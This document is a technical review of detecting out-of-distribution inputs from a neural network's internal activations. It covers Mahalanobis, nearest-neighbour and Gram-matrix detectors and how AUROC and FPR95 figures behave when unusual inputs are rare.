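# Detecting unusual inputs from the activations inside a neural network

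## What is summarised, what "shape" means, and how a detector is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained neural network differs in kind from the network's training data. It is needed because a network returns an answer for any input in the right format. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will put a photograph of a bowl of soup into one of the ten, and the probability it assigns to that answer does not reliably show that the input is unusual. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

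Many detectors therefore use the numbers a network computes internally on the way to an answer. Researchers record those numbers for the training data, condense them into short summaries, and measure how far a new input's summary lies from those of the training data. Most such detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a finished network without retraining it, so the network's accuracy on its own task does not change. Researchers still disagree about which layers hold the useful evidence and whether anyone can build a good detector without examples of the inputs it must catch.

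Neighbouring fields work on almost the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by their training and test data. In anomaly detection, the training data may already contain some abnormal examples. Novelty detection trains on clean examples of a single normal class. Open-set recognition leaves some classes of a data set out of training and uses them for testing. Out-of-distribution detection usually treats several classes as normal and takes its test cases from a different data set.

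### Layers, activations and the need to condense them

A neural network is a chain of layers. For a given input, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer consists of channels. Each channel responds to one learned feature, such as a fur-like texture, and has one activation at every position of a grid laid over the image, high where the feature is present and low elsewhere. A transformer, the design behind language models and many newer image networks, works with tokens, which are pieces of words or square patches of an image. Each of its layers outputs one list of numbers per token. In a classifier, the network computes one score per class from the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer. These scores are called logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into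 probabilities.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that illustrates the quantities involved. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and processes it in four stages, each with more channels and a coarser grid than the one before.

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Activations | After averaging each channel |
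|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 2,048 |
| All four | 3,840 | | 1,505,280 | 3,840 |

The input image has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, so the four stage outputs together hold ten times as many numbers as the input. He and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1.28 million training images, whose first-stage activations alone come to about a trillion numbers. A detector that takes account of how activations vary together needs an estimate for every pair of them, and the first stage has 322 billion pairs, far too many to estimate reliably from 1.28 million images. Comparing activations place by place would also treat two ordinary photographs of dogs as far apart if the dog were on the left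 in one and on the right in the other, because the dog would excite the same channels at different places on the grid.

The remedy is an activation summary, a short vector or matrix that represents all of a layer's activations on one input. The most common summary, global average pooling, averages each channel over its grid. For the four stages of ResNet-50, it leaves 3,840 numbers, which form 7.4 million pairs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) summarises the four stages this way and, for transformers, averages over the tokens. ResNet-50 already averages its last stage before computing the logits, so the summary at the last hidden layer needs no extra computation.

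Averaging a channel discards information about how its values vary across positions. Suppose a channel in the last stage has 49 positions. If one position has the value 49 and the rest are zero, the mean is 1. If every position has the value 1, the mean is also 1. The maximum (49 against 1) and the standard deviation (about 6.9 against 0) distinguish the two cases. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that these are the very statistics that reveal unusual images. They tested this by adding a multiple of each channel's standard deviation to its mean before scoring. With Swin-B, a transformer for images, and a score based on the distance to the nearest training images, this reduced the share of unusual images that passed as typical from 69% to 37%, averaged over five test sets. Using the maximum instead of the mean reduced it only to 67%. The 37% comes from the best of several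 pairings of summary and scoring rule. On ResNet-50, the best pairing cut the error by only about 8% of its previous value, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

Summaries can also be far shorter than one number per channel. At each point where the network applies its non-linear function, *COMBOOD* (2026) keeps only the largest and smallest values going in. It uses these alongside the vector of the last hidden layer.

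### From summary to verdict

*A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that fits most of these detectors. For each summarised layer, the detector compares the input's summary with those of the training data and computes a layer score, which measures how unusual the input looks at that layer. It then combines the layer scores into a single score and flags the input if that score passes a threshold.

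The comparison depends on a choice of distance, which Salehi and colleagues treat as a problem in its own right: two images can lie close together in their pixels and far apart in a layer's activations. The combination of layers is where examples of unusual inputs most often enter. A common rule is a weighted sum,

s(x) = α₁d₁(x) + α₂d₂(x) + … + α_L d_L(x),

where d₁ to d_L are the scores of input x at the L layers and the weights α decide how much each layer counts. To fit the weights, a developer needs unusual inputs as well as typical ones. A detector whose weights or settings come from such examples, real or artificial, is outlier-calibrated. Dadalto and colleagues object that weights fitted to one sort of unusual input leave gaps through which another sort passes.

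A plain average combines the layer scores without fitted weights. Krumpl and colleagues avoid separate layer scores by joining the summaries of all the layers into one long vector and making the comparison once. A detector that uses a single layer has only one score, so it needs no weights either.

Choosing a threshold requires only typical inputs. The usual practice is to score a set of typical inputs that were not used to fit the detector, then set the threshold so that 95% of them are classified as typical. Some papers give high scores to unusual inputs and others to typical ones.

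### Three meanings of "shape"

Researchers use the word "shape" for different things, and a detector built on one of them can miss what another would catch.

Within a single layer, shape can mean the pattern of one input's activations. Each channel's moments describe part of this pattern, including the mean of its values, their spread and how lopsided they are. These moments distinguish a channel with a single peak from an evenly active one. A Gram matrix describes which channels are active together, by recording how strongly each pair is active at the same positions. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to green. A picture with green stripes and a picture with grey stripes beside a green lawn can have the same two channel averages but different Gram matrices.

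"Shape" can also mean the shape of the training data as a whole. An input's summary is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the summary, and typical inputs fill some region of that space. Detectors assume different forms for this region. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction, assumes an ellipsoid. Recording the lowest and highest training value of each number gives a box. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no overall form and only checks whether training points are nearby. These methods can give different results even in simple cases. If two channels nearly always rise and fall together, an input with one high and the other low may be inside the box but well outside the ellipsoid. If the training points form a ring, its empty centre is inside the ellipsoid but far from any training point.

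Dadalto and colleagues use "shape" to describe the curve they get by plotting an input's layer scores against depth, which they call the input's trajectory. They observed that the curves of unusual inputs differ in shape from those of the training data, most visibly over the last five layers they recorded. A detector that only averages the scores cannot distinguish an input that scores 1, 2 and 3 at successive layers from one that scores 3, 2 and 1, because the averages are the same even though the curves run in opposite directions.

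"Activation shaping" is a separate idea. It covers methods such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE, which clip, remove or rescale activations in the last hidden layer before computing a score.

### Typical, near and far

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. For example, a picture of a car is OOD relative to a collection of animal pictures. The paper does not count a change of style alone as OOD, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier should label it as one.

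An unusual input can be harmless. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) points out that the events labelled as anomalies in surveillance video include a bicycle on a walkway and a person running.

OOD data are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, since both are also collections of object photographs. They first removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first edition, defined near sets as differing from the training data only in subject matter, and far sets as also differing obviously in style.

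This division by content became ambiguous with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how badly detectors did on them. Near inputs are therefore harder than far ones on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were sorted. Greater distance does not always make detection easier. Krumpl and colleagues added "extreme" test sets, such as handwritten digits given to an ImageNet classifier, and several detectors that work from the logits did worse on them in some settings.

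### AUROC and FPR95

Two figures appear in almost every results table. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unusual input scores as more unusual than a random typical one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of unusual inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of typical inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

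Suppose a detector gives 20 typical images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five unusual images the scores 6.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. There are 100 pairs of one unusual and one typical image. The five unusual images score higher than 6, 18, 19, 20 and 20 typical images respectively, so the unusual image scores higher in 83 of the 100 pairs and the AUROC is 83%. A threshold just above 19 accepts 19 of the 20 typical images (95%). It also accepts two of the five unusual images, so FPR95 is 40%. Some papers, including one by Dadalto and colleagues, report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 100% minus FPR95, or 60% here.

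FPR95 has a second definition, which measures something different. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which proposed the detector ODIN, treats typical inputs as the positive class, as do Hassan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat unusual inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of typical inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unusual ones. In the small case, that means catching all five unusual images. The threshold has to drop below 6.5, which also flags 14 of the 20 typical images. FPR95 is then 70%, while the first definition gave 40% from the same scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both definitions in published work, and some papers that gave none. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because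 swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

Benchmarks score a detector on each unusual test set separately, but a user has to choose one threshold before knowing what inputs will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set so that 95% of typical images passed. ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures, 11.4% of a set of scenes, and 50.9% of a set of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%. They also show that a detector can reach 100% AUROC with almost no gap between its scores for typical and unusual inputs, so a slight error in placing the threshold ruins its performance.

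### What rarity does to the figures

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unusual inputs are. The usefulness of an alarm does. Let π be the share of unusual inputs in the stream, T the share of them that the detector catches and F the share of typical inputs it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is then

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

On ImageNet, averaged over ResNet-50 and two transformers, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of about 90%, slightly ahead of the next-best method, and an FPR95 of about 36%. Take the 36% as the share of unusual inputs accepted, so that T is 64% and F is 5%. If 100,000 images arrive and 100 of them are unusual, the detector catches 64. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms, or 78 for each catch. The same detector looks very different in a stream with more unusual inputs:

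| Unusual inputs among 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 32,000 | 2,500 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 6,400 | 4,500 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 640 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 100 | 64 | 4,995 | 1.3% |

It is uncertain how the 36% should be read. Krumpl and colleagues describe a threshold that keeps 95% of typical inputs, but they ran their tests on the OpenOOD code. If the figure instead follows the definition of Zhang and colleagues, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 unusual images but raise 35,964 false alarms. On either reading, the 36% is an average over several test sets. On SSB-Hard, a near set, FPR95 with ResNet-50 was 82.7%. On the first reading, the detector would catch 17 of 100 unusual images from that set, with the same 4,995 false alarms.

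Test sets hide the effect because they contain many unusual cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or malfunctioning AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through software tools). Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. When they set the share of attacks to 2%, their own detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It used records of tool calls rather than activations, but the same formula applies. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), precision stayed near 0.97 to 0.99 at every threshold tried, in a test where 144 of the 165 agent runs had failed.

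The rarity of the target inputs can change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13, because the ensemble flags genuine images 9.4 times as often. For video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, about nine a second, and notes that a detector with an area under the curve of 0.7 to 0.9 can produce more false alarms than any reviewer could handle.

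*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can review. A team with time for 200 alerts per 100,000 inputs can flag at most about 0.2% of typical inputs. AUROC and FPR95 are not enough to calculate how many unusual inputs a detector still catches at that threshold, which requires the full ROC curve or a test at that setting.

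## 2017 to 2018: distances measured at every layer

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector for a classifier in 2016, as a baseline for later work. It flags an input if the highest class probability from the softmax is low, so it needs no access to the inner layers and no examples of unusual inputs. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it separated photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 95%.

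The baseline works when unusual inputs receive lower probabilities than typical ones, even if both are high. The scenes, for example, still received 72% on average. The baseline works poorly when the two groups receive similar probabilities. A network trained on newspaper articles to label parts of speech gave its chosen labels an average probability of 93% on weblogs, and the AUROC was 61%, where chance is 50%. This was a hard case because weblogs are close to newspaper prose.

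ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, still uses the softmax but widens the gap between the scores of typical and unusual inputs. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before computing the probabilities. It also shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the top probability.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that detectors should not use the softmax. A class probability compares the known classes with one another, so it can be high for an input that is far from all of them. Suppose a summary is a single number, and two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. An input at 1 has an 88% probability of belonging to the upper class. An input at 10 has a probability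 above 99.9999%, although hardly any training data would lie near 10. The squared distance to the nearest class mean is 0 for the input at 1 and 81 for the input at 10, so a detector that uses this distance can flag the second input as unusual.

### The distance to the nearest class

For each class c, Lee and colleagues average the summaries f(x) of its training images to obtain a class mean μ_c. They then compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, which records how the summaries vary around their own class means. It is the average of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all the training images, where c is the class of image x. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input to its nearest class is

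d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues use −d(x) as a confidence score, so that typical inputs score high.

Suppose a summary consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a single class has its mean at (0, 0). The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, while (0, 1.5) has 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is more unusual, even though it is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, because the training data hardly vary in that direction. If a second class has its mean at (0, 2), the minimum squared distance for (0, 1.5) falls from 9 to 0.5²/0.25 = 1, and the point looks typical.

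The matrix also accounts for numbers that vary together. If two numbers each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the squared distance from (0, 0) is about 1 for the point (1, 1) and 20 for the point (1, −1).

A covariance matrix shared among the classes is more likely to have the inverse needed to compute distances than a separate matrix for each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 channels. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so separate matrices for each class would need some correction. *Igeood* (2022) notes that even the shared matrix often has no inverse, in which case the detector uses a substitute called the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse ignores any direction in which the training data do not vary, so an input that differs from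 them only in such a direction receives a distance of zero.

The theoretical argument for a shared covariance matrix assumes that the summaries of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If every class has the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. The term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) appears in the density of every class, so it cancels out of these probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which grows as an input moves away from all the classes.

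A softmax classifier can work well on summaries that are not Gaussian, so its success does not show that they are. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the summaries "might" follow Gaussian distributions. To support this, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and found about the same accuracy as with the softmax.

### The perturbation and the layer weights

Before taking the final measurement, the detector alters the input slightly:

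x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d(x)).

The gradient ∇ₓ d(x) shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the distance. The detector changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction reduces the distance, then runs the altered image through the network and measures the distance again. This helps if the distance falls more for typical images than for unusual ones. Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

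They applied the whole procedure at several depths. At the end of each block of layers, they averaged every channel over its grid, estimated class means and a covariance matrix, and computed a layer score M_ℓ(x) = −d_ℓ(x). Since the perturbation aims to reduce the distance at one particular layer, each layer requires its own altered image and another pass through the network. A logistic regression then combines the scores:

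P(typical) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + α₁M₁(x) + … + α_L M_L(x)))).

Fitting it means choosing the constant b and the weights α so that the result is close to 1 for typical images and close to 0 for unusual ones. A layer whose scores do not help separate the two groups gets a weight near zero.

Lee and colleagues obtained these results with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the unusual inputs. The last column gives the share of house-number images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of typical images.

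| Detector | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| Distance, last hidden layer only | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| Distance, last hidden layer, with perturbation | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Distance, all layers, no perturbation | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| Distance, all layers, with perturbation | 99.1% | 96.4% |

The plain distance at the last hidden layer beat the softmax baseline but detected far fewer house-number images than ODIN. Either addition made it better than ODIN. The inner layers therefore held useful evidence. On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, scores from lower layers often separated scenes and Tiny ImageNet pictures from CIFAR-10 images better than scores from the final layer did.

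Both additions depend on examples of unusual inputs. Lee and colleagues chose ε and fitted the weights on a validation set of 1,000 images from each pairing of typical and unusual data. So the detector that caught 96.4% of the house numbers had been fitted on other house numbers from the same collection. The researchers acknowledged that a developer may have no such examples, and they repeated the tests using adversarial images instead, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

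The substitute for real unusual images worked well in some cases and badly in others. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of scenes caught stayed at 91.4%. With a ResNet trained on the same data, it fell from 90.9% to 56.6% for scenes and from 91.9% to 41.9% for house numbers. Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector outperforms ODIN even when theirs is tuned without real unusual images and ODIN is tuned with them. In their results, it caught a larger share than ODIN in 15 of 18 combinations of network, training data and test data. The three exceptions all used house numbers as the unusual images.

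### Neighbours instead of Gaussians

Two other designs from 2018 also examined every layer, but compared an input with the training examples nearest to it.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured in how many directions the data spread out around an input. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface, doubling the radius gives four times as many, and in a solid eight times. The rate at which neighbours accumulate therefore indicates the dimension of the data nearby, called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). From the distances r₁ to r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

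LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · (log(r₁/r_k) + log(r₂/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k)) ]⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because nearly all of them lie close to the outer edge, as happens in a space of many dimensions.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, but an attacker can change any pixel and so can push an image out of that region in many directions. The altered image's neighbours then come from several parts of the data and lie in many directions around it. In a constructed example, a normal point and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but the normal point had an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point had an LID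 of 4.36.

The detector estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer from random batches of 100 normal training images and combines the estimates by logistic regression. Lee and colleagues later used the same approach to weight their layers. The regression needs examples of adversarial images, normal images and images with random noise. The noisy images are there so that it does not learn to flag harmless noise. Against the strongest attack tested, the AUROC was 99.2% on handwritten digits, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on house numbers. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 82.4% for one of the simplest attacks. The estimates on CIFAR-10 began to separate adversarial images from others only in the layers after the convolutional ones, and most clearly at the softmax. However, detectors of adversarial inputs have failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

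*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) used the labels of the neighbours instead of their distances. For each layer, the method finds the 75 training inputs whose activations are closest in direction to those of the new input. It then counts how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a label other than the proposed class j. This count, α(x, j), is low if most of the neighbours at every layer have the label j. An image whose neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones will have a high count for either label.

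To decide whether a count is high, the method compares it with counts for typical inputs that were not used in training, called reference inputs here. For each candidate class j, it computes the share of reference inputs whose count for their own correct class is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network has four layers, so an input has 300 neighbours, and 60 of them have labels other than the predicted class. If 90 of 750 reference inputs have counts of 60 or more, the credibility is 12%.

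This calculation needs no examples of unusual inputs and no layer weights, since every neighbour counts equally. It also supplies a natural threshold. If new typical inputs come from the same source as the reference inputs, at most about 5% of them will have a credibility below 5%. The method requires a lot of storage and searching because it keeps the activations of all the training data at every layer. The early layers alone can have tens of thousands of activations per input, so Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search. Their method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy on digits, house numbers and traffic signs.

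For images from unfamiliar classes and for geometrically distorted images, they reported a credibility below 10%, compared with softmax probabilities of 20% to 50%. Ordinary inputs can also have low credibility, so these figures are not a detection rate. On images of house numbers, where the classifier made more mistakes, the credibility of ordinary test images was spread over the whole range.

Both neighbour methods ignore how far away the neighbours are. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the LID estimate unchanged, because the formula uses only their ratios. A picture of soup has high credibility as a frog if its nearest training images are all frogs, however little it resembles them. The Mahalanobis distance would grow in both cases. Lee and colleagues also tested LID on out-of-distribution images, which Ma and colleagues had not designed it for, and the Mahalanobis detector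 did better in every test.

### Why the distance works

The Mahalanobis detector was successful, but Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, pointed out that its Gaussian assumption conflicts with how a softmax classifier works. The classifier chooses a class largely by the direction in which a summary points, so the summaries of each class spread outwards from the centre like a spoke. Classes that spread in different directions cannot share one covariance matrix. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a digit classifier with only two numbers in its last hidden layer so that they could plot the summaries, and found that the shared ellipses fitted the classes poorly.

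To find out what the distance was measuring, they split it into parts. Principal component analysis finds the independent directions in which data vary and orders them from the most variance to the least. If yᵢ is an input's displacement from the mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data in that direction, then

d = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 512 numbers, they compared the first nine directions with the other 503. The first nine held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify images with an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512. The remaining directions gave an accuracy of only 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, the order was reversed:

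| Part of the summary used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 directions | 93.9% |
| First 9 directions | 88.1% |
| Other 503 directions | 94.1% |
| Ordinary distance, no division by variance | 89.3% |

The evidence thus came from directions that the classifier hardly uses, in which training images vary little and unusual images vary more. The formula helps explain why the first nine directions matter so little. Over the training data, the average of yᵢ² equals λᵢ, so each direction contributes 1 to the distance on average, whatever its variance. Nine directions out of 512 therefore make up less than 2% of a typical image's distance.

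Kamoi and Kobayashi then discarded the class labels and measured the distance from a single overall mean, with a single covariance matrix. The AUROC for house numbers was again 93.9%. With all the layers and the perturbation, it was 99.1% both with and without labels. Across 18 combinations of network, training data and unusual data, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point when the weights came from the same kind of unusual images as the test. When the weights came from another kind, either version could score clearly higher, and in one case the version without labels was 33 points better.

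These results undermine Lee and colleagues' explanation of their detector, but not its measured performance. The derivation from the softmax suggests that the distance measures confidence in a class, but a version with no classes usually performs as well. The detailed split into directions covers only one network and one unusual data set, so the balance between directions may differ elsewhere. Later variants, including Relative Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++, changed how the distance treats the summaries of the last hidden layer.

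Combining the distance with the softmax should help if they draw on different evidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to the logistic regression and fitting the regression's weights on house numbers. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 74.1% to 86.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, but fell from 85.1% to 70.0% for a ResNet trained on the same data. The two scores contain different information, but the fitted weights do not always combine them well.

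### The distance in 2026

Researchers still use the distance at several depths, in a simpler form. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use it to decide how far to rely on a finished network's prediction. They fit one class-blind Gaussian to each block of the network, compute the squared distance D_j(x) at each of the m blocks, and take a plain average:

D(x) = (D₁(x) + D₂(x) + … + D_m(x)) / m.

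For ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, they use the outputs of the four stages. For ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, they use all 12 blocks and the final normalisation layer. They report that in deeper networks, including the intermediate blocks gives a better signal than the last layer alone. On ImageNet, they estimate the means and covariances from 1% of the training data, or about 12,800 images.

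TrustMix turns the distance into a weight T(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance grows. When the task is to predict a quantity, it mixes the network's prediction p_f with a cautious fallback p₀:

p(y | x) = T(x) · p_f(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p₀(y | x).

By default, the fallback is a broad distribution with the mean and spread of the network's predictions on its training data. For classifiers, the method mixes the logits. It learns the rule that converts distance into trust only from typical validation data. This is possible because some typical inputs lie farther out than others, and the network tends to do worse on the farther ones. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant validation inputs, performance on shifted data usually fell much more than when they removed the same number at random.

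A plain average gives more influence to layers whose summaries vary in more directions, because the training data's average squared distance at a layer equals the number of those directions. If the four stages of a ResNet are summarised by one number per channel, the averages are 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and the last stage contributes 53% of a typical input's total. Dividing each squared distance by the length of its summary would remove this imbalance without needing any unusual examples.

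Ziomek and colleagues also checked whether larger distances go with worse predictions. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rise in exactly the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet with the transformer. It was only 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power and 0.09 for a network trained on Amazon reviews and applied to Yelp reviews. The shifted images in these tests were corrupted versions of familiar subjects, which the OpenOOD benchmark does not count as out-of-distribution. The correlations therefore measure how well the distance predicts a network's errors, rather than how well it detects images that show something new.

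## 2019 to 2022: channel statistics, Gram matrices and combined tests

Lee and colleagues had fitted their Mahalanobis detector on examples of unusual inputs. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups looked for ways to use every layer of a trained network without needing such examples.

### Channel means, deviations and z-scores

In *Detecting out-of-distribution samples using low-order deep features statistics* (2019), Quintanilha and colleagues summarised each channel by the mean and standard deviation of its activations and gave these numbers to a logistic regression. This early method still needed unusual examples. Sastry and Oore report in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) that its results were comparable to those of Lee and colleagues, even though it did not perturb the input. The method can therefore be used on inputs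 such as text, which have no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel.

The regression learned from both typical and unusual inputs. Sastry and Oore object that such a detector does not transfer to other unusual inputs or other networks, so a developer would have to train a new one for each combination of network, training data and unusual data.

Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, recorded how each neuron behaves for each class. They ran the training images through a finished network, kept the images that it classified correctly, and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every neuron's activation for each class. For a new input, a neuron with activation a has the z-score

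z = (a − μ) / σ.

If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, an activation of 9 has a z-score of 2. Averaging the z-scores over all the neurons in a layer gives one score per class, and a high score means that the input fits the class badly. The published formula keeps the signs of the z-scores, so taken literally, it would let a neuron three standard deviations above its mean cancel out one that is three below.

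Meegahapola and colleagues also proposed a score based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They normalise the layer's activations and compare the resulting pattern with the average pattern for each class. Doubling every activation changes the z-scores but not the normalised pattern, so the KL score stays the same.

To test the KL score on outliers, they took a network trained on handwritten digits and compared three rules for rejecting an image: a softmax probability below 0.95, a KL score above 0.65, or both at once. The table gives the share of images rejected.

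| Images | Softmax rule | KL rule | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 100% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 79.77% | 97.69% | 79.27% |
| Two digits combined in one image | 41.74% | 98.32% | 41.71% |
| Ordinary digits | 0.68% | 15.36% | 0.89% |

The KL rule caught nearly all the pictures of combined digits, but it also rejected 15% of ordinary digits, compared with the usual 5%. The combined rule rejects only images that fail both the KL and softmax tests, so it cannot catch more outliers than the softmax rule alone. Meegahapola and colleagues favoured the combined rule for its high rejection of outliers and low rejection of ordinary digits, but their figures do not support this preference. They also reported that the combined rule rejected 0.89% of ordinary digits and the softmax rule only 0.68%, which is impossible for the same reason, so at least one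 of those figures must be wrong.

### The Gram method step by step

Sastry and Oore's own detector needs no examples of unusual inputs. It checks whether the activity in the inner layers fits the class the network predicts. If the network labels an image as a dog, but its channels show a pattern never seen in training images labelled as dogs, the image is probably unusual. The detector describes this activity with Gram matrices, which earlier researchers had used to capture the texture and style of pictures.

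To compute a Gram matrix, write a layer's output as a table F, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. The matrix is then

G = F Fᵀ.

Each entry of G is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, with activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). Both channels are active only at the third position, so their shared entry is 2 × 1 = 2. The diagonal entries pair each channel with itself, giving 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 and 0 + 9 + 1 = 10. The matrix is [[5, 2], [2, 10]].

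Sastry and Oore found that some unusual images escaped detection because many tiny activations added up to an ordinary total. They therefore also computed matrices of higher order, in which they raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards:

G^(p) = (F^p (F^p)ᵀ)^(1/p).

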